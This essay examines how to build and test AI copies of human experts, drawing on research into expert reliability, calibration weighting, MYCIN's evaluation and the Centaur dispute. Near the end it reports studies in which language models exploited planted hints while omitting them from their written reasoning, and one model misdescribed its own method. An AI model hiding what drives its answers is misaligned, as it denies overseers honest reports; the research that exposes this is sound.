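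These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first study counts matching answers and the second measures whether a twin tracks the differences between people. Suppose that 80% of surgeons would operate on a certain kind of patient. A copy of surgeon A that always recommends operating would match a typical surgeon on 80% of such questions without capturing anything specific to A. Anyone building a copy of a named expert should therefore check that it predicts that expert better than a copy of a typical expert would. Both studies asked ordinary people about attitudes and everyday choices, which may be easier or harder to reproduce than professional judgment.

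*AI Expert Twin* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI copy of the Chinese jade carver Tiecheng Zhang. The researchers interviewed him and recorded him designing, carving and teaching apprentices. They plan to divide the recordings into episodes and describe each in three layers: what he does, which concepts and materials are involved, and how he makes decisions, such as whether to stop when the stone feels different. Five numbers would represent his general leanings, including his appetite for risk and his attachment to tradition. The approach could help learners see why two masters make different but defensible choices.

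The team has not yet finished the twin or tested it with learners, and the paper gives no method for working out the five numbers from the recordings. In one of the paper's imagined exchanges, a tutor program tells a learner that Master Zhang recommends slowing down because a change in resistance can mean a higher risk of fracture. The program can show the learner the source passage if Zhang said this in an interview, but if a model inferred it from general writing about stone, the program attributes to him something he may never have thought. Yuan's team would have experts check that the descriptions reflect real practice, which again requires the expert to be available.

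A company could also build such an agent from a departing employee's emails and documents, without an interview. Those files contain the reasons the employee gave to others, which may differ from the real ones as much as the medical professor's lectures differed from his work on the wards. The files also tend to omit whatever the employee settled by phone or in the corridor.

### Can general training supply an expert's judgment?

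A test of research judgment suggests that organisations cannot yet count on language models to acquire expert judgment from general training, which would reduce the need to record it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, to judge proposals for new studies. No procedure settles this kind of decision, because nobody can look up which proposal was better.

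The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. At first they agreed only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments the researchers felt strongly confident about. The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised the estimated agreement to 77%.

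That estimate is indirect because often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals in a pair. For each proposal, the team randomly drew a score from the researchers in the other discussion pair, then counted how often the proposal with the higher score was the one labeled as preferred. For the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

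The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. Most others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, even though both were among the best models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Still, the results suggest that a model's skill at other tasks doesn't reliably predict how closely it will match the researchers' preferences.

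Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. This suggests that the models and the researchers judge proposals by different criteria, since a researcher might prefer a proposal that strays from the question but is more likely to work.

The comparison may be unfair to both the researchers and the models. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. Unlike the models, the researchers also had a discussion before settling on their scores.

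A model can be better than experts at some parts of research and still be a poor guide to what they would choose, so disagreeing with experts does not show that its judgment is poor. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, mention broader analyses claiming that AI's taste in experimental research now exceeds a human expert baseline. Their own test compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared models' proposals with what whole research communities published in 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025. They matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

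The models in *TASTE* judged the proposals without seeing any of the researchers' earlier judgments, so the test does not show how much such examples would help. The researchers also wrote comments on the proposals they scored. A further test could give a model one researcher's scores and comments on some proposals, then have it predict that researcher's verdicts on the rest. This would show whether a model can learn something about the researcher's judgment from these records that it does not learn from general training.

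## Whether the expert's judgment should be copied

A model that learned one researcher's verdicts perfectly would also learn that researcher's mistakes. Experts are also inconsistent and disagree with one another, so anyone building a copy has to decide whether to aim for the decisions the expert made, the ones the expert would have made on a good day, or the ones that would have turned out best. The choice depends partly on whether the expert has real skill.

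### When experience produces skill

Gary Klein, who helped develop the critical decision method and built his career on admiring experts, spent several years comparing views with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work documented experts' errors. They found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, so that cues the expert can perceive are reliably connected to what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

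The judgment of nurses in newborn intensive care meets both conditions, so hospitals have good reason to preserve it. Infection produces early signs, and the nurse soon finds out whether the baby was ill. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Interviews about particular incidents revealed the cues they used. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

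Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so a trader has no stable cues to learn. Long-range political forecasting has a similar problem. Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. A faithful copy of such an expert would reproduce their way of deciding, but its forecasts would be no better than those readers' forecasts.

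Feedback can be missing even where the environment is regular. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, gives the example of life insurance underwriters, who usually see claims only many years after their decisions. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century doctor often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands, so he gave them the disease, and his records would have shown excellent predictions.

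An expert's confidence doesn't show that their judgment is skilled, because people can also feel sure of unskilled intuitions. Skill also often covers only part of a job. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, so an organisation should apply the two conditions to each kind of decision separately.

### Experts who contradict themselves and one another

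Skilled people also change their verdicts on the same evidence. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had compared about seven months earlier. When examiners changed a decision, they usually changed it to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite verdict. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast tissue twice, six months apart.

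| First verdict | Same verdict the second time |
|---|---|
| Prints come from the same finger | 89.1% |
| Prints come from different fingers | 90.1% |
| Invasive breast cancer | 92% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% |
| Benign, with atypical cells | 53% |

The borderline diagnosis has by far the lowest figure, and borderline cases are where people most want an expert. The interval between sittings may matter too. In *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, self-agreement in describing breast ultrasound images fell from a kappa of 0.77 after one month to 0.56 after three. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance alone and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If two readings match on 80% of cases and chance would produce 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

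Different experts often agree less than that. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* includes a review of 12 studies in which pathologists graded ductal carcinoma in situ. Kappas for the grading features ranged from 0.23 to 0.78, and most were below 0.60. The safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed on only 53% of comparisons before discussion. A program trained on the combined files of experts who disagree this much doesn't copy any one expert's judgment, and its answer on a disputed case may depend on which expert filed more cases.

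An expert's inconsistency also limits how often any copy can match the expert's verdicts. Suppose the furnace operator gives each batch its usual verdict nine times in ten and the opposite verdict otherwise, for no reason that anyone could record. A program that always gives the usual verdict will match the operator's next one 90% of the time, and no program can do better, because nothing in the record predicts the slips. A program that also slips at random one time in ten will match only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which is also how often two of the operator's own verdicts on the same batch agree.

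The ceiling is lower if the wavering affects only some batches. An operator who never wavers on 64% of batches and in effect tosses a coin on the other 36% also repeats 82% of verdicts (64% plus half of 36%), but the best copy of this operator matches only 82%. For yes-or-no decisions, a retest figure of 82% therefore puts the ceiling between 82% and 90%. If a program matched 97% of new verdicts, its builders should check whether the verdict had leaked into the files it was reading. By the same arithmetic, the agents' scores in the simulation of 1,052 Americans were probably slightly too high, because they were measured against people's 81% agreement with their own earlier answers, and a perfect copy could have exceeded 81%.

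### Choosing which expert to copy

When experts disagree, somebody has to choose between them, often without knowing who is right. Years of service are a poor guide, because some people become competent and then stop improving. Robert Hoffman's *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems* (2023) sorts better methods into five classes and recommends using at least two of them, ideally three.

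| Class of method | Example |
|---|---|
| Career interviews | Estimating the hours someone has spent forecasting the weather, as opposed to being at work |
| Professional standards | Checking who has qualified to issue official forecasts |
| Performance on familiar tasks | Measuring how much a forecaster's accuracy exceeds that of a forecast from climate records alone |
| Patterns of consultation | Asking staff whom they would call about a broken turbine |
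| Cognitive task analysis | Having forecasters map the concepts of their field, then asking another forecaster to check the map |

Only the performance measures require knowing the right answers. A project for American electric utilities had no time to use them because experts were about to retire. Managers instead named people who were the only expert on something important, or who could handle rare events such as the failure of a unit that breaks down once in ten years. They left out experts on equipment that the company was about to replace. This identifies the people whose departure would hurt most, but not necessarily those with the best judgment. Bolger warns that reputation and position may not closely match ability, and an investment firm could choose its star trader in the same way. Hoffman also notes a lack of documented cases in which combining methods failed, so the reliability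 of combining them is hard to judge.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a numerical alternative, the Classical Model, which weights experts by their answers to "seed" questions, whose true answers are known to the analyst but not to the experts. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which the expert thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure.

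The calibration score is the p-value of a statistical test, roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate at least this far from the expected pattern by chance. An expert with the pattern 1, 9, 9, 1 scores 1, one with 2, 8, 8, 2 scores 0.62, and one with 4, 6, 6, 4, whose ranges were much too narrow, scores about 0.006. A second score is higher for narrower ranges, so that experts can't earn a large weight just by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

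In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analysed 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level. They set the experts' weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Weighted panels earned a better combined score than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. The improvement came from narrower ranges, while average calibration fell from 0.54 to 0.43.

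They also tested whether experts differ only by luck, by repeatedly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If luck explained all the differences, the real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. However, weighting the experts may improve accuracy less than asking them for ranges does. A plain average of the experts' middle figures had errors 1.65 times as large as those of the weighted panels and 1.46 times as large as those of panels that combined full ranges with equal weights.

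An earlier comparison favoured Cooke's method over equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the method's own scoring formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights. Bolger and Rowe (2014), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that unequal weights are unlikely to help much because expertise is hard to measure. They consider ten seed questions too few and, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments.

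The answers to seed questions may also share a cause. In one panel, eight of the 21 questions asked how many terrorist attacks had occurred in different regions in 2016. A worldwide surge that year could have made a well-calibrated expert wrong eight times for a single reason. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated questions linked in this way, and the standard test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Holding back some questions at random does not solve this, because the surge affects those too. There is therefore stronger evidence that experts differ than that 20 questions can rank two particular experts. The method also measures how well people estimate quantities, which a superb surgeon might do badly.

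### Three possible targets

Copying an expert's judgment exactly, including the mistakes, makes sense when the organisation wants to know what that person would have said. For instance, the only standard for reproducing a jade carver's style is the carver's own choices. But the copy also keeps the expert's biases, and these harm people where outcomes matter.

A cleaned copy drops the expert's occasional lapses but keeps the expert's usual policy, including any error the expert makes every time. To make one, the builder can take the most common of several verdicts, ask the expert to mark old mistakes, or fit a smooth formula to the expert's judgments. Goldberg used formulas to model clinicians, and his models proved more accurate than the clinicians.

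A model can be trained on what happened instead of on the expert's verdicts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between clinical judgment and mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was better in 63, about equal in 65, and worse in eight. Most of these tasks had weak and noisy cues, which a formula can use consistently. Lenders have largely replaced loan officers with algorithms for this reason.

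The conditions are strict, though. The builder needs confidence in the list of variables, a reliable measure of success, many similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and a world that is unlikely to change soon. A unit that fails once in ten years supplies few similar cases. At the furnace, the plant can see whether the 300 batches it passed later cracked, but not whether the 200 it held back would have. Every passed batch burned yellow, so the outcomes contain no evidence about orange flames. To get that evidence, the plant would have to pour metal that its expert thinks is bad.

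### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

A program can surpass the experts it imitates without any outcomes to learn from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) trained models to predict the next move in records of human chess games. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, and another only from games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at a rating of around 1500.

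They did this only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At temperature 1, a model plays each move as often as it expects a player to. Near 0, it almost always plays the likeliest move. Suppose that 40% of weak players find the best move in some position, while the other 60% are split equally among ten different blunders. At temperature 1, the model blunders 60% of the time, as the players do, but near 0 it almost always plays the best move, because only 6% of players choose any given blunder. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting, a model at temperature 1 cannot beat its best expert, because it only matches the experts' average result. They also prove that a low temperature can improve on a single expert whose mistakes are random, which is encouraging for an organisation with only one expert.

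But a third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers suspect that these players' moves varied too little for voting to help, and found less variety in common positions. They stress that removing errors is not evidence of new ideas. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested voting with simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, yet a model trained on 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly. But real people often share misconceptions. If every operator at a plant learned the same wrong rule from the same foreman, a model trained on all of them would apply it more consistently than they did.

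Abreu and colleagues propose that a model can still surpass its sources if people write mostly about what they know best, because well-informed answers then dominate the training data. But a model that outperforms everyone it learned from is no longer a faithful copy of any of them. That is welcome in chess, where everybody agrees on what winning means, but less welcome where the expert's own standard was what needed preserving.

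### When the noise may be a signal

Cleaning a record is safe only if it removes only errors. Bolger discusses soil judges who considered materials that were irrelevant to the classification they were making, which looked like a failure of expertise. He suggests that these materials may matter in other tasks the judges often face, so checking them helps rule out exceptions, though it might also be just habit. He also cites studies of loan officers that give some support to the idea that people notice rare, decisive facts that a statistical model misses.

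Kahneman and Klein call human inconsistency the only plausible explanation for Goldberg's result, but Ganzach's reanalysis suggests that the formulas also discarded some steady habits. Cleaning by majority vote can lose rare exceptions too. If the furnace operator held back one yellow-burning batch because it smelled of sulphur, the program would discard that verdict as a slip, and the file would lose its most informative record. The fingerprint study avoids this difficulty because examiners saw the same images twice, so differences in the prints couldn't explain a changed verdict. Two batches with identical entries could still differ in ways the file didn't record. An engineer can ask the operator about the odd verdicts, ideally within days, while the operator may still remember the smell.

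## Testing whether the system follows the expert's reasoning

After deciding which of the expert's judgments a system should reproduce, an engineer must test whether it reproduces them, and on what grounds. Counting matching answers requires only the expert's answers to cases the system has not seen. Testing whether the two still agree when the details of a case change requires new cases, and usually the expert to judge them. Testing whether they agree for the same reasons requires evidence of how each reaches an answer, and the explanation either gives may be wrong.

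### Counting matching answers

A plain percentage of matches is misleading when one answer is much commoner than the other. Suppose that an operator at another plant passes 180 of 200 test batches and holds back 20. A program that passes everything matches 90% of these verdicts without any skill. A second program also matches 90%, but in a different way:

| | Program passes | Program holds | Total |
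|---|---|---|---|
| Operator passes | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| Operator holds | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The two programs differ in kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960. The operator and the second program each pass 90% of batches. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of batches. They actually agree on 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. For the program that passes everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

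Kappa treats all disagreements alike, but the only errors that matter may be passing batches that the operator would hold back, and the second program passes half of those. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the operator and the program each held back half of all batches, the same 90% match would give a kappa of 0.8. A builder should therefore look at the whole table and not compare kappas from very different sets of cases.

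Testing is also harder in medicine because several prescriptions may be reasonable. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, therefore had outside specialists judge the program's treatments. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records, with at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial. The team collected ten prescriptions for each case. One was MYCIN's, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the others came from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. These eight people had no connection with the project, could use textbooks and had no time limit.

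Eight specialists from other institutions then wrote their own recommendation for each case and rated the ten prescriptions, without knowing that one came from a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator considered it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative. An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice was MYCIN's.

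| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where most evaluators accepted (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

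No one scored higher than MYCIN's 65%, but its lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings. With ten cases, the safe conclusion is that it performed about as well as the specialists. The evaluators were not the doctors who had supplied MYCIN's rules, so the study measured whether independent experts would accept the advice, which is a looser test than whether the program agreed with its own experts. In all three cases where MYCIN's prescription lacked majority support, it was penicillin alone, and at least half of the evaluators wanted a different treatment, generally two drugs. This looks like a consistent preference for fewer drugs, and if it came from MYCIN's Stanford experts, the program lost marks for reproducing their judgment accurately.

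Passing such a test is little evidence that a system follows the expert's reasoning. *Major Lessons from This Work* points out that MYCIN could have gone down its list of 120 organisms one at a time, asking for evidence about each. The consultation would have been tiresome, but the diagnoses would have been the same, so scoring the prescriptions could not distinguish this procedure from the one MYCIN used. The score would not distinguish causes from coincidences either. MYCIN's rules had the same form whether they recorded a cause, a definition or a coincidence. As an example of a coincidence, its builders mention that *E. coli* had infected a higher proportion of left-handed than right-handed people at their institution. A rule based on handedness might even raise a program's score on that institution's files.

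### Changing the case

One way to find out what a verdict depends on is to present two versions of a case that differ in a single feature. At the furnace, four rules fit all 500 files, and two extra batches are enough to separate them:

| Orange batch from supplier A | Yellow batch from supplier B | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Pass | Colour |
| Pass | Hold | Supplier |
| Hold | Hold | Strict (yellow and from A) |
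| Pass | Pass | Lax (yellow or from A) |

The engineer gives both batches to the operator and the program and checks whether they choose the same row. In general, a yes-or-no verdict can at best halve the number of remaining rules, so separating 1,024 rival rules takes at least ten cases, and more if the engineer cannot find cases that split them evenly. Because experts are inconsistent, each case needs repeating. If the operator errs at random one time in ten, the majority of three verdicts is wrong 2.8% of the time.

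The method finds only differences that somebody thought to look for. Neither extra batch would separate the colour rule from the thermometer rule, because that requires a salted flame. Changing one feature can also create an impossible case. If an engineer changes a 40-year-old alcoholic patient's age to four and leaves the rest of the notes alone, the doctor's verdict is of very little use.

Pairs of cases are useful even when the answer stays the same. In one of the ten meningitis cases, the patient had purpura, purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin, which helped to identify the infection. Yu and colleagues note that MYCIN would have treated for that infection even without the spots, based on the patient's age and spinal fluid. Asking the specialists what they would have done without the spots would have revealed more about whether they shared MYCIN's reasons than another matching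 prescription would.

Small changes to test items often reveal weaknesses in systems that do well on ordinary tests. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Matt Gardner and colleagues (2020) had specialists slightly edit test items from ten language datasets, usually in ways that changed the right answer. Models did markedly worse on the edited items, by up to 25% on some datasets.

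When the correct answers are known, an engineer can also compare which cases the expert and the system get wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of cases. A figure well above that suggests a common source of error. Kappa can measure the excess if its two categories are "right" and "wrong" instead of "pass" and "hold". Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2020) compared errors this way for image recognition in *Beyond Accuracy*. Neural networks of different designs made very similar mistakes to one another, but their mistakes overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance. In the chick study, by contrast, the instruction sheet made novices' errors resemble the professionals'.

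Shared mistakes are better evidence that the system follows the expert's reasoning than shared correct answers are, because there are usually many sound ways to reach a right answer and fewer ways to reach the same wrong one. Some mistakes overlap only because the case is hard, since almost any method will fail on a blurred photograph, so it helps to have a second expert judge the same cases. If the system's errors overlap with the second expert's as much as with the first's, the system has probably not learned anything specific to the first expert.

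### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments, and the debate about it is over whether it matches people's reasons or only their answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. They trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

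The score was the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did, averaged over all choices. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and psychologists' specialised models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

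Binz and colleagues also tested whether agreement held when the task changed. In one experiment, players choose spaceships to search planets for treasure. Centaur was trained on that version but not on one with magic carpets, where it scored 0.51 against the specialised model's 0.61. On a gambling game with three options, it scored 0.42 against 0.98. The three-option game was only partly new to Centaur, because its training data included games with two options and games with more than three, while the specialised model had to reuse its settings from a two-option game.

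Critics replied that Centaur might be getting these results from a surface pattern in people's successive choices, which are related. For instance, someone who has pressed a key several times tends to press it again. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even when the prompt contained no task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the history of choices was missing. Centaur may therefore have relied on past choices, much as the driving programs copied the previous action.

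In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text for the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best. One version removed the instructions, another kept only the keys people had pressed, and a third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. With the instructions removed or replaced, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the keys, it did so on two. It did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of the removed text. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

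The test with false instructions is only limited evidence against Centaur. The rest of the prompt still showed the participant pressing various keys despite the instruction to press J, so a system meant to predict that participant's next choice would be right to expect the same pattern to continue. Removing the instructions also leaves the written record of what participants saw, did and earned, and a reader could often work out the task from that. The results with keys alone are harder to explain away, but they show that the history of key presses was enough to beat some rather weak competitors, and Centaur predicted best when it had more than that history.

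Other critics tried situations outside the training data. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that nobody had severely tested Centaur and that simple manipulations produce wildly implausible behaviour. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a *Science* news article reposted by Kritik Bakis, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond.

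*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) compared Centaur's error patterns with people's on a card-sorting test that Centaur had not trained on. The player must discover a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur made substantially more perseveration errors (sticking to a rule that has stopped working) and set-loss errors (dropping a rule that still works) than people do. A specialised model also predicted people's choices on this test better than Centaur did.

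Binz's team had not answered questions about the altered instructions when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the magazine that four tasks do not refute the broader programme but do "shift the burden of proof". Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that, on new tasks, Centaur predicted people better than the model it came from did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This supports the claim that Centaur generalises but does not address how it handles instructions.

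The most direct answer came from outside the team. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the prompt step by step for eight of them. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − score with altered prompt) / (ln k − score with full prompt),

where k is the number of possible answers and ln k is the score for guessing. With two answers, guessing scores 0.693. If a model scores 0.44 with the full prompt and 0.48 with an altered one, R is 0.213/0.253 = 0.84.

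| Prompt | Average R over 27 experiments |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| Contents also masked ("a shape", "some points") | −0.12 |
| Only the history of choices and a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

So instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found, but what participants saw and the results they got mattered a great deal. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. As it should, this hardly changed predictions in a task where the trials were independent, but did change them in one where each offer depended on the previous answer.

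These results call for caution, first because the models tested were relatives of Centaur, not Centaur itself. Second, a negative R means that the models did worse than guessing. Missing information alone cannot explain this, since a model with no information can still assign equal probability to every option. Some of the drop probably came from the masked prompts being unlike anything in training. The experiment still rules out the simplest explanation, that these models rely on choice history alone.

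Another of their findings may matter more to anyone building a copy of an expert. On new participants in familiar experiments, eight models of very different sizes scored almost the same, between 0.509 and 0.537. On 18 experiments outside the training data, the same models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. A builder choosing among them by answer agreement could hardly have told which would handle change well.

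### Looking for evidence of reasons

The order in which people ask for information is a clue to what they are considering, which is why Clancey objected to the order of MYCIN's questions. To use this clue, an engineer gives the expert and the system the same opening facts, hides the rest, and records the order of their requests. Suppose a doctor asks about the duration of the illness, a stiff neck, travel and alcohol, in that order, while the program's order is duration, alcohol, stiff neck and travel. Four questions make six pairs, and four of those pairs are in the same order for both. A random order would match three pairs on average, so one case with four questions proves almost nothing, but a consistently higher average over several dozen cases would be hard to attribute to chance.

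In *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating a Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy* (1988), Clancey describes his program NEOMYCIN as a model of one physician's diagnostic reasoning and judges it by two standards. The first is sufficiency, which he tested by using the strategy in settings that demand expertise, such as giving advice and teaching. The second is plausibility, which he defended by arguing that the nature of the task and the limits of human thinking would lead a doctor to such a procedure. Both standards are reasonable, but a strategy could meet them without being the one this physician used. A stricter test would be to compare the order in which the program and the physician ask questions on new cases.

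A second source of evidence is the expert's opinion of the system's explanations, but approval alone is weak evidence. In experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice and explained a choice they had not made. An engineer can make approval stronger evidence by borrowing the design of the MYCIN study and mixing the system's explanations with the expert's own from months earlier, a colleague's, and some deliberately false ones, all in the same format. If the expert accepts the false explanations as readily as the system's, the approval is not evidence that the system follows the expert's reasoning.

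Language models can write out their reasoning before answering, but that text often leaves out what drove the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings that rewarded following a planted clue to a wrong answer. The models came to exploit the clue on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

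Other tests give milder results. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used no planted hints. They asked paired questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for models that systematically argued for the same answer to both. They estimated the rate at 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The low figure does not undermine the 25%, because a model can avoid contradicting itself and still leave out a hint. Oh and Gobet cite a study of choices between gambles by Zhu and colleagues (2025), in which a model's written reasoning causally affected how well it predicted people's choices. All these models are well behind current ones, so the percentages should not be applied to those, but planting a cue and looking for it in the text works on any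 model. A factory could add supplier codes to its program's prompts and check whether the code ever changes a verdict without appearing in the stated reasons.

The last source of evidence is the model's internal activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal path approximated the sum while another computed its last digit, and combining them gave 95. When asked how it got this correct answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1. It had misdescribed its own method, much like the professor who taught his students a diagnostic procedure he did not use.

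In a medical example from the same paper, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested disturbed vision. Inside the model, the researchers found activity representing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. When they suppressed that activity, the suggestion changed. Someone building a copy of a doctor would want to know something close to this, which is the diagnosis behind each question. However, the researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A builder can reasonably use it to identify which surface patterns to test for, but should then confirm each suspicion by changing the case.

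### Whether the expert's real reasoning is out of reach

A sceptic might object that no test can ever show whether a system shares the expert's reasons, because we would first need to know what those reasons are. The expert's own account is unreliable, as the stocking shoppers showed, and nobody can trace a living operator's thoughts the way researchers trace a network's computations.

Agreement in reasons, as defined here, doesn't require access to private thoughts. It concerns what the answers depend on, which can be tested by observing behaviour. If the operator's verdict still tracks the colour of the flame when the supplier changes, and stays the same when only the supplier changes, then it depends on colour, whatever the operator believes. An interview can suggest which features to vary, and a mistaken suggestion only leads to some wasted tests. Two people whose verdicts depend on every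 feature in the same way might still think differently, like Hoffman's two formulas for the same judge, but they would never disagree about a batch.

Testers only ever vary some features, so a finite list of tests cannot guarantee that the system will agree with the expert in a case nobody foresaw, such as the meningitis fungus that arrived on the wind. An expert's understanding matters most in such cases. Agreement in reasons is therefore always a matter of degree. This is not a reason to reject testing which features a judgment depends on, since asking the expert for reasons would not guarantee agreement either.

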